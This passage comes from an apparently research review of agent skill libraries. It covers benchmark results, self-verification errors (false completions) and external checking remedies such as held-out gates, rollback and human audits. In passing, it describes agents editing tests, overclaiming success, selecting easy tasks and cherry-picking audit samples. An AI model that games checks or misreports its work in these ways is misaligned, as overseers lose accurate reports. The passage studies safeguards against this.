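*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence against skills that agents write for themselves. It tested agents on 84 tasks from fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and software engineering. A skill here is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Agents worked without skills, with skills that people had written and selected, or with skills they wrote themselves. Fixed test programs scored the results, so the agents' own judgments of success did not affect the scores.

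Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. Self-generated skills lowered it by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations of model and agent software that supported them. Most of this loss came from GPT-5.2, which dropped 5.6 points. The other four combinations, all using Claude models, changed by about −0.3 points on average, so the skills appear to have had no effect on them.

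The agents wrote these skills before trying the task, so the result shows how useful a model's unchecked advice is, as if a library had a checker that passed everything. It can't show what false completions do, because there was no attempt to judge and no decision about which skills to admit. Li and colleagues found that the advice was often too vague, for example recommending a data-processing package without explaining how to use it. In specialised fields, the models often didn't realise that they needed special knowledge. *SoK* repeats the 1.3-point figure but gives a somewhat different explanation, that the heuristics were incorrect or overly specific.

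Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in a later version of *SkillsBench*, with 87 tasks and newer models. An agent wrote skills for a task without solving it, and then a fresh agent attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
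| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses of 8 to 12 points are much larger than before, but the two results don't establish a trend because both the procedure and the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests ways of improving skills on this benchmark, counts 79 tasks shared by the current set of 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks had changed too.

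Li and colleagues then read some of the runs to see what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 audited runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content doesn't explain those runs, and the cause of the overall loss on these two systems is unclear. The audit also covered only tasks with extreme differences. In one Claude Code run, the writing session had already produced a correct file, but it had been told not to solve the task, and it used up the run before the solver delivered anything.

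One case does look like a faulty skill doing damage. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. Ten days later, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, so even this case is less clear than it seems.

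### A correct verdict can still admit a poor skill

The same audit found that a self-written skill beat the curated one on a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads. The agent had written the skill inside the environment where the task would be graded. The skill was specific to that page. It named the faulty components and listed every element that the test would inspect.

A checker judges whether a program completed one task, but the skill library stores the program for use in future tasks. If Voyager's program for mining iron walks to the coordinates of one known deposit, the critic can correctly pass it even though it will be useless in another world. The program did complete its task, so this is not a false completion, and a better checker of the same kind wouldn't catch it.

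*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap using verdicts from outside the agent. It groups 180 tasks into families that share an underlying procedure. An agent attempts three tasks from a family, and after each eligible attempt a separate model call reads a summary and the test results, then decides whether to write or revise a skill. The library is then frozen, and the agent attempts three harder tasks from the same family. One places the procedure inside a broader request, one offers a shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and one requires combining several skills.

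In one version, the agent starts from an incomplete skill written with human help and revises it after failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 37.8% of the learning tasks without skills and 51.1% when it repeated them with its revised library. This 13-point gain did not extend to the harder tasks, where it passed 38.9% with or without the library, so testing only on the learning tasks would have overstated the library's benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on the harder tasks fell from 35.6% without its library to 28.9% with it.

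Lei and colleagues also let agents reuse records of their past attempts, and the records often worked better than the skills written from them. The skills seem to leave out details that matter later. Since test programs supplied the feedback throughout, false completions can't be the main reason that these libraries failed to transfer. The benchmark's designers set all the tasks, but an agent that sets its own tasks has the same problem of writing a general procedure from a few episodes.

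### Harm from size alone

A library can also get worse by growing, even if every skill in it works. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, puts Voyager among the simplest kind, which add or refine skills without removing or merging them. One controlled study in the survey found that performance declined sharply beyond roughly 64 to 128 skills. In another, realistic but irrelevant skills could cancel the apparent benefit of curated ones. Li explains that new skills eventually add distractions faster than they add useful options. A Voyager run of 160 rounds can store at most 160 programs, so its library may just reach the size where this starts to matter.

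The *SkillsBench* results for curated skills are consistent with this. The skills raised the pass rate by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The two groups contain different tasks, so something other than the number of skills may explain part of the gap. Curated skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills led the agent to follow a heavier procedure than the task needed, or replaced a simpler approach that would have worked.

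False completions add to the size problem, because a faulty skill takes up space even if the agent never calls it. If Voyager retrieves five programs from a library where 34% of the programs are faulty, and faulty ones are as likely to be retrieved as sound ones, an average of 1.7 of the five will be faulty, and all five will be sound only about 12% of the time.

To separate the two harms, researchers would have to vary the number of skills while keeping the faulty share constant, and then do the reverse. The largest stress test among these studies, in *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), changes both at once. It uses libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, built by adding deliberately damaged copies to 229 curated skills. Some copies were out of date, some expected the wrong kind of input, and some were redundant. The damaged share rose from 15% to 90% as the library grew. Agents used the libraries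 to plan household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

| Agent | 200 skills | 1,000 skills | 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOps, which checks that skills fit together and maintains the library | 79.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Language model that ranks the skills and makes a plan | 51.0% | 49.7% | 49.4% |
| Search by keywords and similarity | 43.4% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Agent that repairs skills as it uses them | 41.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% |

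The search-based agent lost 7.5 points and the others lost very little, even though nine in ten skills were damaged at the end. But the test is mild. It compares the agent's planned sequence of steps with a reference sequence, so a program that would crash when run lowers the score only if it changes the plan. The damaged copies also sat alongside working originals, whereas after a false completion, the faulty program may be the only one the agent has for that task.

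*SkillOps*'s lead of about 30 points is also misleading, because the rival agents in this test had to work out details such as which object to handle. When Song and colleagues supplied those details at 200 skills, the language-model planner reached 70.6%, which cut the lead to 8.9 points.

None of these studies counted the false completions in a library that an agent built from its own tasks. The surveys could also give readers too much confidence in such libraries. Li's survey lists Voyager's check as a unit test and groups it with execution tests, but the check is a language-model critic. *SoK* makes the same mistake in one place, although its table of systems gives "Self-verify" as Voyager's signal. An execution test can have a false acceptance rate near zero for whatever it tests, but readers can't assume that of a language-model critic.

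### Retiring skills

Li concludes that a growing library needs some way to remove, merge or demote skills. There is less evidence on how well this works. When Song and colleagues switched off the step in *SkillOps* that retires skills, success fell from 79.5% to 73.2% with 200 skills, and by about the same amount with 1,000. Switching off all library maintenance lowered success only slightly further, to 71.9%, so retirement overlaps with the other repairs and its separate contribution is hard to judge. Maintaining the library before seven other agents used it raised their success by only 0 to 2.9 points.

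The retirement rule would also miss many false completions. The published algorithm removes a skill only if it is seldom useful and has a duplicate. This keeps the only copy of a rarely used skill, but it also keeps a faulty program that has no duplicate. Such a program remains unchanged until the repair step, which rewrites skills with a high failure rate.

Both steps depend on a record of which uses succeeded. A benchmark can supply that record, but an agent working alone has only its own judgments. Suppose an agent retires any skill that fails in most of its first five uses, and its checker wrongly passes a random 10% of failures. A skill that never works would pass three or more of the five checks less than 1% of the time, so the rule would remove nearly all such skills. But if the checker makes the same mistake every time it judges a skill, that skill passes all five checks and stays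 in the library. Re-testing therefore has to use different evidence to catch systematic errors.

### When a self-built library helps

Voyager's results are the best evidence in favour of self-built libraries. After the learning runs, Wang and colleagues emptied the agents' inventories, moved them to a new world and set four tasks: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each agent had three attempts per task, with up to 50 rounds of prompting. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 19 rounds on average. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 and needed about 30. AutoGPT failed all 12 by itself but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library.

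The researchers chose these tasks, but the skills came from tasks that Voyager had set itself, and each task ends with an item that the game records. The library was therefore useful despite whatever false completions it contained. The arithmetic of faulty skills allows for this. If a sound skill saves b rounds, a faulty one costs c, and a share f of the skills is faulty, the library saves time on average when

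(1 − f) × b > f × c.

At f = 34%, a faulty skill would have to hurt the agent almost twice as much as a sound one helps it before the library did more harm than good. In Voyager, a faulty program may waste only a round or two, because the game reports errors and the solver can read the code. The harm is much greater when an agent trusts a stored skill and delivers its output without checking it, as the solvers did with the scanned object.

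Voyager saves a program only after the program has run in the game and passed a check, though an imperfect one, whereas the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote instructions for work they had not yet done. Minecraft tasks also share many steps, so a program that smelts iron is useful for dozens of later goals, while the harder tasks in *SkillEvolBench* were designed to make procedures fail if they fit only the original examples.

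The benefit of skills also depends on what the model already knows. Curated skills helped most in the natural sciences, by 28.8 points, and much less in software engineering and mathematics, by 11.6 and 9.7. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the relevant procedure the models had learned in training. So the model is least able to write skills, or to tell whether an attempt has worked, in the fields where skills would help most. Voyager was in a better position because GPT-4 knew enough about Minecraft to recognise most of the evidence of success, but still needed several attempts to write a working program.

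## Ways of checking from outside the agent

An agent that works alone in a field it knows poorly has a lot to gain from an outside check. Designers rarely take over the whole check. They may fix the criterion, replace the judge, change the evidence, test skills again later or inspect a sample of verdicts, but each method leaves the agent in control of other parts. Most of the measurements below come from benchmark tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about tasks that agents set themselves.

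### Fixing the criterion first

The surrounding software can store an agent's success criterion before the attempt begins, in a file that the agent can read but not change, so that the agent can't fit the criterion to the result. For example, an agent that plans to "improve the error messages" of a program might have to commit to making the program print the file and line at fault for each of ten listed bad inputs, and it couldn't later count a change of colour as the improvement.

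An agent that commits to a criterion early can still choose an easy one. In the earlier search-function example, the loose criterion passed 50 attempts that the user would have failed. The user could have prevented those wrong passes by reading the criterion and sending it back. This takes one short reading per task, however many attempts follow. The approver has to know what the task is for, so a second agent, like the one that reviewed contracts in Rajasekaran's harness, is a weaker approver than the user.

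The remedy is hard to apply to exploratory tasks, because an agent may not know what a good result looks like until it has seen a few bad ones. A workable rule would let the agent revise its criterion but require it to seek approval again and restart the attempt. The agent still judges the result itself, and can wrongly report that all ten messages are right.

### Another judge and better evidence

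Replacing the judge can be as simple as starting a new conversation with the same model or a different one. The software gives the judge the task, the criterion and the finished work, but not the conversation in which the agent did it. This removes most of the leniency that models show towards work in their own turn, but it helps much less when the judge sees only an account of the work, as in the customer-service runs. Each verdict requires a model call or a short session.

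A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The four-attempt example in the last section ended with about 42 working skills and 22 faulty ones. Suppose a second judge examines all 64 and also passes 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 38 working skills and 2 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share falls from 34% to 5%. If it repeats half of the first judge's false passes and catches 90% of the others, about 12 faulty skills remain, or 24%. Two copies of one model may well share errors to a degree closer to the second case.

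Checks that inspect the state of the world or run code do not rely on the agent's account. If the agent reports a refund but the database has no record of it, the task fails, however confident the report. These checks still miss anything they don't cover, such as a reckless route to a correct result or an input nobody thought to test.

Someone also has to write a check for each kind of task, and Voyager uses a critic to avoid this. Li rates running tests as high in cost per skill and narrow in coverage, since a skill that passes one test may fail elsewhere. Li rates a language model with a rubric as medium on both. The agent must also have no access to the check, because agents that can edit tests sometimes do.

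### Admitting a skill only if it helps on other tasks

Held-out admission guards against skills that fit only one task, by testing each skill on tasks that played no part in writing it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, apply this rule to a single document of instructions for a frozen model. (SkillOpt is a different system from SkillOps, the library-maintenance system in the last section.)

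Yang and colleagues divide each benchmark into training, selection and test tasks. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current document. A second model reads the successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions or replacements, by default no more than four. The software runs the agent on the selection tasks with the edited document and keeps the edits only if the average score is strictly higher than before. Within the same pass through the training tasks, the second model also sees the rejected edits and the drop in score they caused. Yang and colleagues use the test tasks only for the final score.

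With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score over six benchmarks from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3, and the final documents needed only one to four accepted edits. It matched or beat every rival in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. Yang and colleagues credit the gate with keeping harmful edits out, but their table of component ablations doesn't include the gate. It covers the limit on edits, the memory of rejected edits and a slower kind of update.

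An edit can also raise the average score while breaking some tasks. If it fixes 21 selection tasks and breaks 20, the score rises by one task, so the gate keeps the edit. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage by running SkillOpt on five benchmarks with four models. Depending on the benchmark and model, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already do.

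Chance can also make a useless edit look like an improvement. Suppose ten proposed edits make no real difference, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of five points. The highest-scoring edit will look about eight points better than it is, on average, and the gate will probably admit it. Wang and colleagues call this effect the Optimizer's Curse, an existing term.

SAGE therefore compares the old and new documents task by task. Let w be the number of tasks that the agent solves only with the new document, and ℓ the number that it solves only with the old one. A setting λ, which is at least 1, says how many newly solved tasks are needed to make up for one broken task. SAGE accepts an edit if all of these hold:

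- w − λℓ is greater than 0;
- ℓ is no more than a set share of the tasks that the old document solved;
- p is below a chosen threshold, where p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w].

Bin(n, q) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The coin is fair when λ = 1. Eight wins and no losses then give p = 1/256, or 0.4%, which passes a 5% threshold. Five wins and three losses give p = 36%, and 21 wins and 20 losses give p = 50%, so SAGE would reject both.

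SAGE broke a smaller share of solved tasks than the original gate in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on the LiveMath benchmark, the share fell from 36.5% to zero. A gate that rejected every edit would break no solved tasks, so the final scores are better evidence. SAGE had the higher score in all 20 pairings, and on LiveMath it raised the score from 34.15 to 48.78. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a related rule that commits an update only after several runs confirm the gain.

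Each proposal requires a full run through the selection tasks. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, SkillOpt uses 140. An agent that sets its own tasks has no such collection, and any selection tasks it writes may contain its own misunderstandings. The gate also keeps any edit that scores well on its criterion. In one set of tests in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the criterion was completing a harmful objective, so an edit that helped the agent do harm could become part of the permanent document.

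### Testing again and undoing changes

A skill is tested once, when it is admitted to the library, but the library keeps changing afterwards. The agent in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) plays Minecraft with programs that call one another, and it regularly reorganises them, for example by merging duplicates. A filter first checks each proposed change for errors in syntax, types and meaning, and it rejected 43 of 139 proposals. The software applies the others provisionally and checks the success rate on three recent tasks that involve the affected skills. If the rate drops by more than 20%, the software reverses the change, which is called rollback.

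With three tasks, the success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one extra failure is enough to trigger a rollback. But a skill whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% would still pass all three tasks about 34% of the time (0.7³). There were only 4 rollbacks in 131 iterations with GPT-5-mini and 12 in 180 with the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next. Seven of these 16 followed a drop in performance, and the others followed errors in the reorganisation itself. Shi and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the first filter, though such a short test could also miss gradual damage.

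Shi and colleagues' agent made a diamond tool in all six runs, while Voyager did so in two of six with the same model. The two systems differ in much more than rollback, so this comparison doesn't measure how much rollback contributes. As each agent learned new tasks, the researchers also retested it on ones it had already mastered. Their agent kept its earlier skills, whereas Voyager's success on old tasks fell quickly.

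This system's feedback combines the game's output with a critic's signals, so re-testing may not expose errors that the critic repeats. The system also repairs skills less often once they seem reliable. By its formula, when a repair is due, a skill with a reliability value of 0.2 has an 89% chance of being updated, and one at 0.95 has a 23% chance. A faulty skill that the critic kept passing would therefore become one of the least likely to be corrected.

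Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, found damage that tests at admission can miss. They gave agents five lessons in turn in simulated trading. After each lesson, they froze the agent's skills or notes, tested it on episodes it never learned from, and compared the results with those of an agent that stored nothing. All five skill-writing methods beat that baseline on episodes similar to the lessons, but only two did on episodes that differed more.

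SkillOpt, one of the five, tests edits before accepting them, but after three unrelated lessons it had still lost more of its earlier ability than the baseline. The other four lost less. Lin and colleagues also found that the methods often generated candidates with large gains on unseen episodes, but the updates they selected fell short of those gains. They conclude that judging candidates limits these systems more than writing them does.

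### Skill-V: skills that evidence can refute

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, use every later attempt to test the skills that apply to it. They store each skill as a contract with four parts:

s = (φ, p, ρ, ν).

Here φ is a description of what the skill is for and when it applies, p is the procedure, ρ is a rubric that software can check, and ν is the version. The rubric lists required steps, forbidden behaviour, and conditions that must hold before or after, each with a weight. The software looks for these in the task, the agent's actions and the environment's replies. It ignores the agent's private reasoning, so a step the agent planned but never took doesn't count.

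After an attempt, the software finds the applicable skills and calculates the weighted share of their criteria that the attempt met. If that share is at least 0.7 and the attempt broke no mandatory criterion, the software predicts success. It then compares this prediction with the outcome the environment reports. A rubric may be too loose if the software predicts success for an attempt that failed, and too strict if it predicts failure for one that succeeded.

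One skill instructed the agent to track how many objects it still needed. In a task that required two objects, an attempt passed the rubric even though the agent collected only one. The revised rubric counts distinct objects. Another rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a pointless loop, and a successful attempt failed as a result, so the revision raised the limit to three.

A language model proposes each revision, but it may not change the protected part of φ that defines what the skill is for. The software then applies the old and new rubrics to stored attempts and compares three measures:

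- how often the rubric's prediction disagrees with the outcome;
- the share of successful attempts that the rubric rejects;
- balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that it classifies correctly.

The new version replaces the old one only if none of these measures gets worse. A change to a mandatory criterion must also improve at least one. The test takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to attempt the tasks again, but it is easy to pass. The revised loop rule raised balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.667 but still rejected two thirds of the successful attempts. The stored attempts can include the ones that prompted the revision, so this is not a held-out test.

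Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model while the skill library developed. It succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of tasks on WebShop, a shopping benchmark. To separate the library's contribution from that of training, they fixed the trained weights and changed only the skills. Success on ALFWorld was 78.6% without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one.

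| Version of Skill-V | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Library never changes | 73.4% |
| Adds skills but never revises them | 68.8% |
| Adds skills and revises only after failures | 67.2% |
| Revises without the test on stored attempts | 75.0% |
| Full system | 95.3% |

Without the test on stored attempts, nine of Skill-V's 46 revisions worsened at least one measure, while none of its ten revisions did with the test. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test of 64 tasks, three of which the full system failed. Small differences therefore mean little, including the 2.2 points by which a rival, Skill1, beat Skill-V with a library of 5,000 skills instead of about 200. The 13-task gap between the last two rows is less likely to be due to chance in the test, though retraining a version might also change its score.

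These results depend on the benchmark, which reports whether each attempt really succeeded. If an agent's own critic judged the outcome of a self-set task instead, any failure it mistook for a success would count as evidence that a strict rubric was wrong, and revisions would loosen the rubric until it agreed with the critic. Skill-V also adds new skills without testing them first, and it can restrict a bad skill but not delete it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the lack of deletion and warn that old attempts can mislead if the environment's rules change.

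### Auditing a sample by hand

A person can estimate how often an agent's verdicts on its own tasks are wrong by checking a sample of them. Suppose a reviewer draws 50 tasks at random from those the agent recorded as complete and finds that 5 are not done. The estimated share of false completions is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. If the agent has recorded 1,000 completions, probably between 780 and 970 of them are real.

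For a margin of d on either side of a share p, the reviewer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

checks. With p at 10%, that means about 140 checks for a margin of five percentage points, 385 for three and 865 for two. At ten minutes each, 50 checks take a little over eight hours and 385 take about 64. A short record needs fewer, because the sample covers much of it. For a list of 160 completions, the most that a Voyager run could produce, about 113 checks give a margin of three points. Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If all 50 tasks in the first sample were done, the true share of false completions could still be as high as about 6%.

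The reviewer, or software that the agent doesn't control, has to draw the sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 completions are false, and the agent is asked for 50 examples of its work. It avoids the 200 it is least sure of, which include 80 of the false ones. Only 20 of the other 800 are false, so the reviewer would expect to find about one in the sample and would estimate the false share at 2% or 3% instead of 10%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since anyone asked for examples may pick good ones. The software should also keep the list of completions, so that the agent can't drop entries, and draw the sample after the agent has recorded its verdicts, so that the agent can't take more care over the tasks it knows the reviewer will check.

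An audit measures the error rate but corrects only the errors it finds, here 5 out of about 100. It could also discourage false claims in a model that learns from its reward. Suppose a pass gets a reward of 1, but the reviewer checks 5% of passes and gives any false ones a penalty of L instead. A false claim then gets 0.95 − 0.05L on average, and an honest attempt at the search function gets 0.3, so the honest attempt gets more reward only if L is greater than 13. The penalty wouldn't change a frozen model's weights.

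### When the agent still chooses the tasks

Even if every verdict were right, the agent could build a good record by choosing easy tasks. A stricter check can strengthen this incentive. In the search-function example, a lenient marker who passes half of all failed attempts would pass 65 of 100 attempts at the function and about 97 of 100 spelling corrections. An accurate outside marker would pass 30 and 95 respectively, so the advantage of choosing spelling corrections roughly doubles, from about 32 passes to 65.

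An outside measure of novelty can limit the credit an agent gets for repeating the same success. Voyager's count of distinct items, for example, doesn't rise when the agent collects a fiftieth log. The measure should compare results rather than descriptions, because an agent can describe the same correction in 95 ways. Software could also give less credit for repetition by counting the nth success of the same kind as 1/n, so the 95 spelling corrections would count as about 5 successes. Someone other than the agent would have to decide which successes are of the same kind, and a new result may still be useless.

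A user can instead set the value of tasks, for example by assigning points to a list of wanted changes and letting the agent choose from it. With the values from the earlier example, attempting the search function would earn more points on average than correcting a spelling mistake. The user has to spend time on the list, and the agent won't do useful tasks that nobody thought to include. Leaving part of the agent's time free for unlisted tasks would recover some of these, but the original problem would return for that part.

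Another option is to credit the agent for improvement on hidden tasks that it doesn't choose. Lin and colleagues calculate a suitable measure, the agent's score with its stored skills minus its score with them switched off. This difference would be close to zero for a library of near-identical spelling corrections. Lin and colleagues use it to evaluate methods, not to steer an agent's choice of tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work as a limit. The hidden tasks also have to represent what the user cares about, and running them repeatedly costs money.

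The table compares all these remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Error it removes | Error that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed and approved in advance | Written criterion, informed approver | Redefining success afterwards, loose criteria | Wrong verdicts, approver's misunderstandings | One review per task |
| New conversation or different model | Task, criterion, finished work | Leniency towards the agent's own turn | Shared blind spots, misleading evidence | A model call or session per verdict |
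| Reading the state or running code | Access to the world, a check for each kind of task | False accounts of the work | Anything the check omits | High to build, low to repeat |
| Held-out admission | Separate tasks with reliable verdicts | Skills that fit only one task, lucky edits if tested statistically | A bad criterion, later damage | Many runs per proposal |
| Re-testing, rollback and revisable contracts | Later outcomes, stored versions | Damage after admission, skills that stop working | Errors that the checker repeats | Repeated runs or stored attempts |
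| Human audit of a sample | Random sample, complete record | The errors found, ignorance of the error rate | Errors outside the sample | Hours of a person's time |
| Outside limits on task choice | Novelty, value or progress measured by others | Filling the record with easy tasks | Poorly chosen measures, neglected tasks | Time to set values, or hidden tests |

### The case for keeping self-verification

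An agent that invents its own tasks needs a judge that can assess tasks nobody anticipated. A language-model critic can try to judge any of them immediately and give advice while the solver can still fix its work. It also costs much less than running 140 selection tasks to judge one edit, or paying a person to review every attempt.

Better models may also need less checking, as Rajasekaran found on moving to Claude Opus 4.6. But this argument is strongest for a fixed set of tasks. An agent that sets its own tasks can move on to harder ones as it improves, and its verdicts may then get worse, as the solver's votes did in R-Zero. Recent models also still overclaimed in OverclaimBench's long reviews.

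If the agent checks its own work first, an outside judge needs to examine only the attempts that pass, before a skill enters the library, an attempt enters the training data or a user receives the result. In the example of 100 tasks with up to four attempts each, the solver makes about 266 attempts and the agent's checker rejects about 200, leaving 64 for the outside judge. This misses working skills that the checker wrongly rejects, so an auditor should occasionally sample the rejected attempts too.
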